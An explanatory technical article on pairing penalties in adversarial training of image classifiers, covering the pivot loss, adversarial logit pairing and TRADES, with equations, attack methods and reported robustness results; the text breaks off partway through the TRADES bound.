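# Penalties that pull adversarial embeddings toward clean ones: pivot loss, adversarial logit pairing and their cost in clean accuracy

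## What is a pairing penalty, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A pairing penalty is an extra term in the training loss of an image classifier. It measures the distance between the network's internal representations of an ordinary image and of a copy that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Minimising the loss pulls the two representations together. Researchers proposed the best-known early versions as defences against such attacks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay introduced the pivot loss in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), and Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018).

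### From pixels to a class

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes, including cats. A cat photograph from it is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network that classifies it receives 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The network's layers turn these numbers into a shorter list of features, the embedding. In the 20-layer network that Na and colleagues used, the embedding just before the final layer has 64 entries.

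The final layer gives each class $k$ a raw score, or logit, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the embedding, $w_k$ a list of learned weights and $b_k$ a learned constant. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. If the correct class is cat, the loss is about 0.17.

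The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the two largest logits tie. Since the final layer is linear, the boundary between cat and dog is flat in embedding space and is given by $(w_{cat} - w_{dog}) \cdot h + b_{cat} - b_{dog} = 0$. The same boundary can be highly contorted in pixel space.

### Adversarial examples and the limit ε

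An adversarial example is an image just across that boundary from one the network classifies correctly. Suppose the classifier correctly assigns image $x$ to class $c$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a valid image $x'$ as adversarial if its largest logit belongs to another class and $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Here $d$ is most often the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single colour value.

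A limit of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, or from 84 to 116 if the limit is 16/255. Most CIFAR-10 work uses 8/255, while Kannan and colleagues went up to 16/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some papers leave out the denominator and write ε = 16.

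*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so attackers have to choose the direction of each change.

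### How attacks find them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does this in one step. It computes how the loss $L$ changes with each input and moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. This version is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers the loss for that class instead:

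$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

A one-step attack searches only crudely for adversarial examples, and a network can learn to resist it without becoming robust in general. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 73.9% against one-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, but only 1.5% against an iterative attack with the same limit that targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

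Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack. It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats a small step of size α:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)) \right)$$

The projection Π clips any value that differs from the original image by more than ε. The targeted version replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus. A typical test takes 20 steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction would reach the limit, so the remaining steps adjust the perturbation.

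The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters most on ImageNet, where many classes are closely related. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gives the example of an untargeted attack that makes a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which is not a very interesting error. For this reason, Kannan and colleagues trained and tested their ImageNet models with targeted attacks only. Their choice is defensible, but a targeted attack has a narrower goal, so accuracy under it can overstate the robustness of a defence that an untargeted attack would break.

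Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, allow a black-box attacker to observe the model's outputs. Kannan and colleagues rule out even queries, so the attacker must craft examples on another network and hope they transfer to the target.

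PGD has settings of its own, and a poor choice of step size or loss can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices away from whoever runs the test. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. It runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.
- The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
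- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help.

The loss in the second attack is a ratio of differences between logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The same multiplication can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, which is one form of gradient masking, the condition in which uninformative gradients make a model look more robust than it is.

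AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

### Adversarial training

Most pairing penalties are additions to adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

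$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could succeed. PGD only approximates that solution, so in practice robustness is an empirical claim that stronger attacks can test.

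Adversarial training has remained effective, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still rank adversarial training among the most effective defences and describe the loss of clean accuracy as an obstacle to using it.

A common variant mixes clean and adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave them equal weight:

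$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Kannan and colleagues likewise added the two losses, because this helped preserve clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 images in each batch of 32 with adversarial copies and gave each copy a weight of 0.3, so a copy and its original never appeared in the same batch. Na and colleagues put the originals back, which let them compare each copy with its original.

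### What cross-entropy leaves out

Cross-entropy compares each output only with its label, so putting both copies in the batch does not by itself connect their outputs. Suppose the clean cat has logits of 4, 2 and 1, as above, and its adversarial copy has logits of 12, 10 and 9. Softmax depends only on the differences between an image's logits, so both images get the same probabilities and the same loss of 0.17, even though their logit vectors are almost 14 units apart.

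In an example from Kannan and colleagues, adversarial training perturbs a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog, then trains the network to classify it as a cat again. Nothing in the procedure identifies the original picture. They suggest that supplying this information favours features that carry meaning, such as the position of the cat's ears, over the spurious directions that attacks exploit. Their accuracy figures do not separately test this hypothesis about why the method works.

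Wang and colleagues argue that robustness requires only a constant label, so clean and adversarial representations need not match. They would rather have the representation shift in proportion to the perturbation. Part of their evidence is a CIFAR-10 experiment on training images near the decision boundary. Cutting the perturbation on those images to a tenth of the usual limit, or to zero, made almost no difference to robustness, and a suitable reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. The experiment varied the attack strength and did not include a pairing penalty, so it tests the premise of pairing only indirectly.

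### The general form

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write down a general loss that covers most of the variants. In slightly different notation it is:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x', y) + \beta L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, D(r(x), r(x'))$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on the adversarial and clean images. In the third, $r$ is the representation being compared, $D$ is a distance, and the coefficient λ sets how much the distance counts. Each training step generates adversarial copies using the network's current weights, runs both versions of every image through the network, adds the three terms and updates the weights. This is mixed adversarial training when λ is zero.

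A network can minimize the penalty alone by mapping every image to the same embedding, which makes the distance zero but leaves the network unable to classify anything. Only the classification terms in the loss keep the classes apart, so a large penalty weight λ can reduce accuracy.

### Forerunners

Penalties of this kind predate the pivot loss. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed virtual adversarial training, which finds the small perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, then penalises that change. The method needs no labels and was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Miyato and colleagues already treated the clean prediction as a constant when computing the gradient, and reported that this worked better.

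Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, paired each image with a copy containing random noise to make networks less sensitive to compression and cropping. They left the noisy copies out of the main loss because training on them directly caused underfitting. When they trained directly on copies with moderate noise, the score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 to 6,300.

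*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) penalises the variance of the logits within each group of images that show the same object, such as several photographs of one person. For a group of two, that variance is a quarter of the squared distance between their logits, so the penalty is a pairing penalty up to a constant factor. It targets natural variation rather than attacks, but it too can reduce accuracy on data like the training set. In one experiment, a network learned to detect eyeglasses from training data in which image quality predicted the answer. The penalty cut the error from 65% to 28% on test data that reversed this link, but raised it from 2% to 13% on test data that preserved it.

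### Where the methods differ

Pairing penalties differ in four ways, and the first is the layer they apply to. Pairing embeddings is stricter than pairing logits, because with 64 features and ten logits, the embedding can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any logit. A penalty on logits does not restrict that movement.

The choice of distance also affects the penalty. For the two cats above, any distance between probabilities is zero, while the Euclidean distance between logits is large. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

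The third choice is whether the gradient moves both representations toward each other or moves only the adversarial one, treating the clean one as fixed. The table shows all three choices for the main methods, including TRADES, a 2019 form of adversarial training that *SORA* (2026) still uses as a baseline, and AR-AT, the method of Waseda and colleagues. In the table, KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

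| Method | What it compares | Distance | Side that receives gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | Probabilities | KL divergence | Adversarial |
| Conditional variance penalty | Logits | Variance within a group | Both |
| Bidirectional loss | Embeddings | L1 or squared L2 | Both |
| Pivot loss | Embeddings | L1 or squared L2 | Adversarial |
| ALP | Logits | L2 | Both |
| TRADES | Probabilities | KL divergence | Both |
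| AR-AT | Features from late layers | Cosine | Adversarial |

The last choice is which network supplies the clean reference. Every method in the table uses the network being trained, so the reference changes as the weights change. Two other methods use a second network trained only on clean images. As Waseda and colleagues describe them, LBGAT matches the predictions of the network being trained on adversarial images to the second network's predictions on clean ones, and ARREST does the same with internal representations. According to *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025), ARREST also starts from a network trained on clean images and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples while limiting how much its representations change.

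## How do the bidirectional loss and the pivot loss work?

Na and colleagues (ICLR 2018) wanted to fix the weakness of one-step adversarial training against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples would help, but it is slow because each extra attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. So they kept the faster one-step attack and added a penalty, reasoning that a small change to the pixels should not drastically change the high-level features.

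### One training step

On CIFAR-10, each step starts with 64 clean images. The training program crops each one at random to 24 by 24 pixels, sometimes flips it, then makes an adversarial copy by taking a single gradient step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. Since the crop and flip come first, the two versions of an image differ only in the perturbation. The perturbation limit ε, on the 0–255 pixel scale, is drawn for each copy from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8, restricted to the range from 0 to 16, so small perturbations are the most common.

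All 128 images then go through the network together. If $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $k$ the number of adversarial copies, the loss is:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m-k} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} D(h'_i, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the embeddings of a clean image and its copy. The weight λ applies to the copies' classification loss, and λ₂ applies to the pairing penalty. Na and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and λ₂ to 0.0001. For the distance $D$ they tried the sum of absolute differences and the sum of squared differences, found little to choose between them, and reported results for the squares:

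$$D(h', h) = \|h' - h\|_2^2$$

A weight of 0.0001 is enough for the penalty to matter because the classification part of the loss is a weighted average over the batch, while the penalty is a plain sum over 64 pairs. With these settings, the average's denominator is 64 + 0.3 × 64 = 83.2, so one unit of cross-entropy on an adversarial copy adds 0.3/83.2, or about 0.0036, to the loss. A pair whose embeddings lie 6 units apart has a squared distance of 36 and adds about the same amount.

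Raising λ₂ improved accuracy under iterative attacks but lowered it on clean images. Training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3, which Na and colleagues attribute to shrinking embeddings that make the classes overlap. They recommend a very high weight only for strongly adversarial environments.

The penalty applies to the features just before the softmax layer. Na and colleagues also tried it on earlier layers, assuming that early filters could learn to ignore pixel-level noise, but it worked best on the last embedding. They think this is because a penalty there lets more of the convolutional filters learn the similarity between clean and adversarial embeddings. To see the effect, they reduced the embedding of a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to two numbers and plotted it. As an iterative attack grew stronger, the embeddings of a normally trained network easily crossed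 into the regions of other digits. With the pivot loss, they moved much less, and the clean embeddings of each digit also lay closer together.

The penalty doesn't use labels, so it pulls the adversarial embedding toward the clean one even when the network misclassifies the clean image. If the network mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the penalty pulls the adversarial image's embedding toward dog-like features, and only the cross-entropy terms pull the other way.

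### What the stop-gradient removes

The bidirectional loss and the pivot loss have the same formula and the same value. They differ only in backpropagation. Consider the two embeddings first as free points. The derivatives of the squared distance are:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial h'} = 2(h' - h), \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial h} = -2(h' - h)$$

The bidirectional loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the adversarial embedding and the clean embedding $h$, so gradient descent moves the two toward each other. The pivot loss puts a stop-gradient on $h$, which sets the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero, so only the adversarial embedding moves.

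Suppose the embedding has two features, with the clean image at (3, 1) and its adversarial copy at (1, 2), so the squared distance between them is 5. With a step size of 0.1, either loss moves the copy to (1.4, 1.8). The bidirectional loss also moves the clean image to (2.6, 1.2), and the squared distance falls to 1.8. The pivot loss leaves the clean image at (3, 1), and the squared distance falls only to 3.2. At the same weight, the pivot loss therefore closes the gap more slowly.

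In a real network, training moves the weights θ, and the embeddings follow. Let $J$ and $J'$ be the matrices of derivatives of $h$ and $h'$ with respect to the weights. If the perturbed image itself stays fixed, the chain rule gives:

$$\text{bidirectional: } \; 2\,(J' - J)^\top (h' - h) \qquad\qquad \text{pivot: } \; 2\,J'^\top (h' - h)$$

The stop-gradient deletes the term $-2J^\top(h'-h)$, which would adjust the weights to move the clean embedding toward the adversarial one. The clean embedding still moves, both because of the cross-entropy loss on the clean image and because the penalty changes the weights that compute both embeddings. To a first approximation, a pivot step of size η shifts the clean embedding by $-2\eta J J'^\top(h'-h)$, which is generally not zero.

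A pivot step can fail to reduce the distance that the loss penalises, even if the step is very small. Take a network with a single weight $w$ and embedding $wx$, where $w = 1$, the clean input is 1 and the adversarial input is 0.8. The pivot gradient is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.32, so a step of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.032. The adversarial embedding rises from 0.8 to about 0.826, but the clean embedding rises from 1 to 1.032, so the gap widens slightly. The bidirectional loss lowers $w$ to 0.992 and narrows the gap. This is an extreme case, because real networks have millions of weights and can move the two embeddings more independently.

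Na and colleagues justify the stop-gradient by treating the clean embedding as the "ground truth embedding". This is reasonable, because under the bidirectional loss part of the gradient pulls the clean embedding toward that of an image built to cause a mistake. But the clean embedding is only the network's current output, which is poor early in training and wrong for some images even at the end. Na and colleagues started each configuration from a briefly pre-trained network (ten epochs for CIFAR-10), which should make the early clean embeddings less arbitrary.

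### Borrowing examples from other networks

A pairing penalty depends on the adversarial copies it gets, and one-step training tends to produce weak ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, or by bending the loss surface near each image until a single gradient no longer points toward a damaging perturbation. They found this bending in the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A one-step attack with a limit of 16/256 gave an error rate of 26.6%, which rose to 64.8% when they took a small random step before computing the gradient.

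The pairing penalty may not rule out this second solution. If the adversarial copy is weak, its embedding may already be close to the clean one, so the penalty can be small even if the image is very vulnerable to a stronger attack.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It takes some of the one-step examples from other networks, which were trained beforehand and stay fixed, so the network in training can't influence how strong those examples are. The method was meant to resist attacks transferred from other networks. For one ImageNet architecture, it reduced the highest error rate under any of the transferred attacks from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%. Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly that it does not make a network robust to white-box iterative attacks.

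Cascade adversarial training, which Na and colleagues introduced alongside the pivot loss, instead takes iterative examples from a network that already has a defence. They chose this approach after testing how attacks transfer between 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16. A network with one-step adversarial training classified 55.8% of images correctly when the iterative examples came from an undefended network, but only 28.5% when they came from another network with the same training. An undefended network classified 2.7% correctly when the examples came from an undefended network and 60.1% when they came from a defended one. Iterative attacks therefore transferred best between networks trained in the same way.

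To apply this, they first trained a network on one-step examples with the pivot loss. They then ran an iterative attack against it on the training images, for every ε from 1 to 16. Finally, they trained a new network on a random mixture of the resulting images and one-step examples computed on the new network. Both networks started from the same initial weights, because in deep networks the perturbations were less similar when the initial weights differed. Cascade training exposes the new network to iterative examples without running an iterative attack at every training step. But the first network's examples do not adapt as the new network changes, unlike those in the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues.

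### Robustness results

On MNIST, where the perturbation limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, both penalties made the model much more robust. Accuracy under iterative FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, rose from 60.2% with one-step training alone to 88.5% with the bidirectional loss and 88.9% with the pivot loss. Na and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches by optimisation for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Of 100 test images, 46 withstood it without a penalty, 81 with the bidirectional loss and 82 with the pivot loss. Accuracy under one-step attacks also rose slightly.

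The two penalties' accuracies never differ by more than one percentage point on MNIST, so these tests provide no evidence that the stop-gradient matters for robustness. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies cover only the pivot loss, so the idea of a ground truth embedding remains untested on colour photographs.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The table shows white-box results for 110-layer networks as the percentage of test images classified correctly, except in the last column, which is a count out of 100 images.

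| Training | One-step, least likely class, ε = 16 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 90.7 | 95.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 4 |
| One-step with pivot loss | 89.4 | 91.6 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 7 |
| Ensemble | 74.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 6 |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 65.7 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 16 |
| Cascade | 72.8 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 33.4 | 5 |
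| Cascade with pivot loss | 76.4 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

The pivot loss raised accuracy under iterative FGSM at ε = 4 by about 12 percentage points when added to one-step training, 17 when added to ensemble training and 9 when added to cascade training. The pivot loss alone did about as well as ensemble training alone. Na and colleagues call the improvement from the pivot loss alone limited and conclude that it is not sufficient against iterative attacks on complex colour images. The 9-point gain probably understates the effect of the pivot loss, because the cascade network trained without it still learned from examples crafted on a network trained with it.

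Adding the pivot loss mostly lowered accuracy under one-step attacks. Under FGSM at ε = 16, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 54.5% with ensemble training and from 95.2% to 91.6% with one-step training. With cascade training, accuracy rose slightly at ε = 16. Comparing the three rows without the pivot loss shows that the borrowed examples caused much larger drops.

Some of that lost accuracy did not reflect real robustness. The one-step network is more accurate on FGSM images (95.2%) than on clean ones, an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. In one of their ImageNet experiments, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86% and 89% on FGSM images. They attributed the effect to attacks that use the true label and advised against using FGSM to measure robustness.

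Na and colleagues saw the effect even though their training attack never used the true label, and they offer another explanation. When ε is between about 1 and 4, the gradient at the perturbed image points slightly against the gradient at the clean image. Going further in the original direction then lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation does less harm than a smaller one.

They also tested iterative examples transferred from seven other networks at ε = 16, and here the pivot loss helped throughout. Accuracy against the most damaging source network rose from 27.9% to 39.6% for one-step training, from 54.7% to 67.7% for ensemble training and from 56.4% to 63.9% for cascade training. These tests do not cover the additional options available to an attacker who can query the target.

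### How strong the attacks were

The main CIFAR-10 attack was weak by present standards. Na and colleagues' iterative FGSM starts at the clean image, changes each colour value by 1 per step and stops after the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. At ε = 4, half the perturbation limit that most CIFAR-10 work now uses, it takes five steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on fast adversarial training, tests its networks at 8/255 with up to 50 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack.

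The same rule allows about 80 steps on MNIST, so the number of steps is less of a concern there than the dataset itself. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning every MNIST pixel pure black or white produces similarly robust models without adversarial training.

The Carlini–Wagner results show how much the five-step attack overstated robustness on CIFAR-10. Na and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 2,000 iterations with each combination of settings. The network trained with cascade training and the pivot loss scored 42.5% under iterative FGSM but withstood Carlini–Wagner on only 15 of 100 images. The pivot loss still improved the count in all three comparisons, but for one-step training the difference was three images, which is less than the standard error of almost four for a count of 16 out of 100.

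In a separate test on 20-layer networks with a larger perturbation (ε = 16), white-box iterative FGSM reduced accuracy to 0.0% both with and without the pivot loss. The network trained with the pivot loss scored 91.7% under white-box FGSM and 58.1% under FGSM examples made on an undefended network, compared with 81.5% and 65.7% without the pivot loss. In both cases, a one-step attacker with full access to the network did worse than one without access, and the pivot loss widened the gap.

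Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern, in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones, as a symptom of gradient masking. Na and colleagues argue that adversarial training differs from gradient masking because the gradient remains visible and is only distorted along the direction of a one-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues call that distortion gradient masking. On either definition, high accuracy under FGSM is poor evidence that these networks are robust.

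Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Cascade training with the unified embedding was one of the two that did not, and they were unable to reduce its claimed robustness. They considered the claim weak, however, because accuracy was 16% at a perturbation limit of 0.015, just under 4/255, where Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved over 70%. They give 16% in the text and 15% in the summary table. Those figures match the Carlini–Wagner counts for the two best networks in the original paper, so they appear to come from that paper and not from a new attack.

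No published work seems to have tested the pivot-loss networks with PGD or AutoAttack. The nearest evidence comes from PGD tests of the training schemes they build on. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD. A network trained on FGSM examples had 98.54% accuracy under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. Three networks with ensemble training scored between 0.85% and 7.11% under PGD, compared with 47.92% for a network trained on PGD examples. Under 20 steps of iterative FGSM, the ensemble networks scored between 6% and 19%, at least two and a half times their accuracy under PGD. If the pivot-loss networks behave similarly, the figures in the table above are too high even for the perturbation limit used to measure them.

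But one-step training can do much better than this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained on FGSM examples had 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. One likely reason for the difference is that this benchmark uses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a short PGD attack on validation images. Na and colleagues don't describe selecting checkpoints this way, so their one-step baseline may have been weaker than necessary, and part of the pivot loss's advantage might disappear against a better one.

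Vivek and Babu also tested a different pairing penalty, which bears on whether the distance term or the training examples held the pivot loss back. It compares the logits of two attacked copies of the same image, one made by FGSM and one by iterative FGSM, and they applied it to a single pair in each batch. When a network starts to mask its gradients, the FGSM copy stops fooling it but the iterative copy still does, so the distance between their logits grows and the penalty increases. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 46.81%, almost as high as training on PGD examples throughout. The penalty was essential, since on MNIST a network trained on both kinds of copy scored 0.97% under 100 steps of PGD without it and 88.76% with it.

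## How does adversarial logit pairing work, and how does TRADES differ from it?

Na and colleagues avoided iterative attacks during training because they require a lot of computation. Kannan and colleagues built ALP on adversarial training with PGD, which is an iterative attack, and moved the penalty from the embedding to the logits. On ImageNet, each training run took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics card each.

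### The ALP loss

Each batch contains $m$ clean images and an adversarial copy of each. If $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the logits of a clean image and its copy, the loss is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z'_i - z_i\|_2^2$$

The first sum is the loss for mixed adversarial training, and the second is the pairing penalty. PGD makes the adversarial copies using only the current network's cross-entropy loss, without the pairing penalty. On ImageNet the attack is targeted, so PGD lowers the loss for a wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

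The squared distance is symmetric, so its gradient pulls the clean and adversarial logits toward each other equally, as in the bidirectional loss. Kannan and colleagues present this as an advantage and describe it as distilling knowledge from clean images into adversarial ones "and vice versa".

The weight λ was 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. These values can't be compared with the 0.0001 that Na and colleagues used, because ALP averages the penalty over the batch instead of summing it. On MNIST, any weight between about 0.2 and 1 worked. On SVHN, weights above 2 gave no improvement over adversarial training alone.

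### Why pairing might help

The argument for ALP is that each part of the training loss narrows the functions the network can learn. Cross-entropy on clean images alone permits functions that fit the training set but behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Adversarial training adds the assumption that small perturbations never change the class. ALP adds the assumption that an adversarial copy should resemble the particular image it came from, not just any image of the same class.

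Suppose a clean image of a cat with fairly dog-like ears has a dog logit of 2, and a clean image of another cat has a dog logit of −1. Adversarial training gives the adversarial copies of both images the same label, "cat". ALP also pulls the first copy's dog logit toward 2 and the second's toward −1, and it sets a target like this for every class.

This explanation may be incomplete. Pairing random clean images, which usually belong to different classes, also improved robustness on MNIST and SVHN, even though such pairs contain no information about which clean image an adversarial image was made from.

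### The robustness reported in 2018

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack. The baseline is the same mixed adversarial training without the pairing penalty.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Attack steps | White-box, baseline | White-box, ALP | Black-box, baseline | Black-box, ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 93.2 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 of 3/255 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
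| ImageNet | 16/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 3.9 | 27.9 | 36.5 | 46.7 |

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) showed within months that the white-box ImageNet result did not hold up for the model that Kannan and colleagues released. A likely reason is that logit pairing can keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018).

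The ImageNet figures are the lowest accuracies under a suite of eight targeted attacks, and the settings in the table are the largest that Kannan and colleagues tried. PGD starts at a random point, and a colour value that starts at one end of the allowed range would need 16 steps of 2/255 to reach the other end. The attack took only ten steps, so it could do little to correct a bad start. The MNIST attack was more thorough, since its 40 steps of 0.01 could cover two-thirds of the allowed range and its images are much simpler.

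The size of the gain was also a reason for caution, because pairing added about 3 percentage points on MNIST and SVHN but 24 on ImageNet, by far the hardest of the three. The paper's abstract reports a slightly larger improvement, from 1.5% to 27.9%, because it starts from the earlier classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained mainly against one-step attacks. The 24-point figure isolates the effect of the penalty by starting from 3.9%.

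Kannan and colleagues also trained a different network, ResNet-101, which reached 30.2% accuracy under white-box attack. They compared this result with two methods that discourage overconfident predictions using less computation. Label smoothing, which replaces each label with slightly softened probabilities, scored 1.6%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, scored 0.1%. All three figures come from attacks of the same limited strength.

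Adversarial examples made on an ALP model transferred well to other networks, a finding that does not depend on ALP being robust. The examples reduced the black-box accuracy of ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the examples were strong because the ALP model had been trained against iterative attacks. They also acknowledged that they had not proven ALP robust and that future attacks might defeat it.

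### The bound behind TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty from a different starting point. They divide a classifier's robust error, the share of images it gets wrong when an attacker may perturb them, into two parts:

$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

The natural error $R_{nat}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{bdy}$ is the share of clean images that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary.

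The CIFAR-10 model released with the paper, for example, has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, according to Zhang and colleagues' code page. Its natural error is therefore 15.08% and its boundary error is at least 31.84%, for a robust error of at least 46.92%. The last two figures are minimums because a stronger attack might find more images near the boundary.

Both errors count mistakes, and a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound them with a smoother loss φ. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. They prove that, for any λ above zero:

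$$R_{rob} - R^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}(R_\phi - R^*_\phi) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

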